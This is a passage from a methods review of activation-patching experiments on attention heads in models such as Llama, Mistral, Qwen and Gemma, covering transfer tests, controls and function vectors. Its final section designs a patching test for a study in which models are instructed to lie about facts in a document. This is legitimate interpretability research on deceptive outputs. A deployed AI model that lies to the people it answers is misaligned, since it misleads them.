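| Llama, comparison | second-ranked | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | third-ranked | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | first-ranked | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | all five | 98% | −0.006 |
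| Mistral, comparison | first-ranked | 95% | +0.126 |
| Mistral, comparison | all five | 83% | +0.088 |

No head passed all four tests. For the comparison task in Mistral, control patches moved the answers about as much as the real patches did. The other patches had almost no effect or moved the model away from the source answer.

A patch can have no effect even if the head does the same work in both prompts. The head may output nearly the same thing for "largest" as for "smallest", perhaps the list of numbers, so that swapping the outputs changes nothing. Quirke tested whether a head carries the difference between two operations. To test whether the head's function stays the same, the researcher needs to patch in something the head is supposed to carry in both conditions, such as a different fact.

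Some of the heads also had little influence to begin with. Removing the third-ranked Llama head for digits lowered the log-probability of the right answer by only 0.12. Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if the model's preferred answer changes, and a head with such a small effect could rarely change that answer when the model is confident.

### How far Quirke's result reaches

Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task. Each task had 25 items in fixed templates, and the results for heads are mostly averages without confidence intervals. The tests don't cover feed-forward networks or larger groups of heads.

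A negative result is only convincing if the method can detect a transfer when there is one. Quirke checked this by adding a function vector to Qwen's residual stream. The vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the rate was zero with or without the vector. The check therefore showed that the method can supply a missing instruction, but not that it can replace an existing one.

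The second setting was a tiny two-layer transformer, which Quirke trained three times to add and subtract single digits. One of the three networks stored the operation compactly enough to patch. Patching made it perform the other operation 94% of the time, up from 4%, while the best random patch of the same size reached 33%. The other two networks had no such compact signal, so they couldn't be used to check the method. Both of Quirke's successful checks changed the residual stream instead of a head's output, and neither shows that patching a head in a large model could override an instruction.

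Quirke also tried expressions such as (a + b) × c in Qwen. The choice between plus and minus was easy to decode from the residual stream, but adding the direction that separated them never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. With 95% confidence, the true success rate each way is below about 11%. But one way, the intervention hardly changed the output, so those 32 failures are weak evidence. A similar test in Llama failed before the intervention could begin.

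### A case in which patches did change the answer

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) got much better results from patching. Each prompt lists arbitrary words in threes, and the third word always repeats the first (the ABA rule) or always repeats the second (ABB). The model is then given two new words and has to supply the third. Wessel studied a circuit in which one group of heads works out the role of each word, "induction" heads predict the next role, and "retrieval" heads find the word that fills it.

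Wessel took the activations of these heads from prompts with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example or none. With one example, patching the whole circuit raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. With no examples, only the induction and retrieval heads could be patched. These are the percentages of correct answers without examples:

| Model and rule | No patch | Induction and retrieval heads | Induction heads only | Induction heads, source with other words | Random heads |
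|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ABA | 1.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ABB | 7.5 | 72.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ABA | 2.5 | 72.0 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ABB | 1.0 | 84.5 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ABA | 0.0 | 44.0 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ABB | 2.5 | 85.0 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 3.5 |

The patches clearly beat the random-head control in every model, both with one example and with none. The shuffled-token control is harder to interpret, because its source prompt follows the same rule with entirely different words. Wessel states that a matched source must beat both controls before the effect can be attributed to the circuit. The induction heads in Llama fail that test, because the shuffled source worked just as well. Wessel instead treats the equal scores as evidence that these heads carry the rule independently of the words. This interpretation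 makes more sense, because the shuffled source still contains the rule, but it means that the shuffled-token comparison can't also serve as a control that the patch has to beat.

The nearly equal scores in Llama, 38.5% and 38%, could also arise if the patch made the model repeat one of the two words at random. Without examples, the prompt is the same under both rules, so such a patch could score up to 50% on each. Patching induction and retrieval heads together gives scores that add up to more than 100% across the two rules, so those patches must carry information specific to the rule or the answer. But the source prompt ended with the same two words as the target prompt, so the retrieval heads could have carried over the answer itself.

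Function vectors provide the best evidence that the rule transferred. Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads in Gemma over many ten-example prompts with different words, which should preserve the rule but no particular answer. Adding the result to prompts without examples gave 86% accuracy on ABA and 88.5% on ABB, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 0.5%. When Wessel also ablated the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13% and 28.5%, so the model still needed those heads to turn the rule into a word. The vectors had to be scaled to 25 times their natural size, at which accuracy on ABA was 2%.

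### Why the two studies differ

One likely reason is that Wessel's target prompts either left the rule open or already followed it, whereas Quirke's asked for a different operation. The Qwen result supports this explanation, since the function vector worked there only when the task was open.

It can't be the whole explanation, because Wessel selected the heads by patching them into prompts with a competing rule. For example, the source might end with "dog cat" under ABA and the target with "cat dog" under ABB, so that the answer to both is "dog". If the patch carries the ABA rule, the target's answer should become "cat", whereas a patch that only copied the source's answer would favour "dog". In Gemma, with ten examples, patching the strongest induction head moved the difference between the two words' logits by an average of 9.0 in the direction the source's rule predicts. This is a large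 effect for one head against a competing rule, but Wessel doesn't report how often it changed the answer, so it may not meet Quirke's standard.

How each study selected its heads probably matters too. Wessel chose heads that move a rule between prompts, while Quirke chose heads whose removal hurts performance, and such heads may supply context that every operation needs. Wessel also patched 16 of Gemma's 208 heads at once in the prompts without examples, while Quirke patched at most five out of several hundred. And Quirke's prompts contain a word such as "before" that specifies the operation, so every unpatched head still has access to it.

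Researchers could run Quirke's transfer test on heads selected by patching to measure how much the selection matters. They could also patch Wessel's whole circuit into prompts with the opposite rule and count the changed answers, which would show how much a competing rule matters.

### A cross-condition patch for the lying study

The lookup heads allow a similar test, with a prediction that differs from the source's own answer. Suppose each question has two options, A and B. In the target run, the document supports A and the instruction is to lie, so the model chooses B. The researcher patches the lookup heads with their activations from one of these sources:

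| Source run | Prediction if the heads look up facts in both conditions |
|---|---|
| Honest, document supports B | the choice moves towards A |
| Lying, document supports B | the choice moves towards A by about as much |
| Honest, document supports A in other words | the choice stays at B |
| Honest, irrelevant document | the choice moves towards an even split |

In the first row, the honest model answered B. A patch that carried this answer would leave the lying model's choice at B, but one that carried the fact should make the lying model avoid B and choose A. The second row shows the size of the effect when both runs come from the lying condition. If the model chooses A on 70% of prompts after a lying patch and on 65% after an honest one, the later layers are probably using the heads' output in much the same way. If the figures are 70% and 10%, the heads probably carry the fact in a different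 form when the model lies, or carry something else on honest prompts.

A patch that merely disrupted the model could also make it choose A more often, but not much more than 50% of the time, and patching matched control heads would show how much disruption to expect. If neither the honest nor the lying patch has any effect, other heads may still be supplying the original fact, and the test doesn't show whether the component does the same work in both conditions. The researcher could then patch more of the candidate heads together, and repeat the test in the other direction, from lying runs into honest ones.
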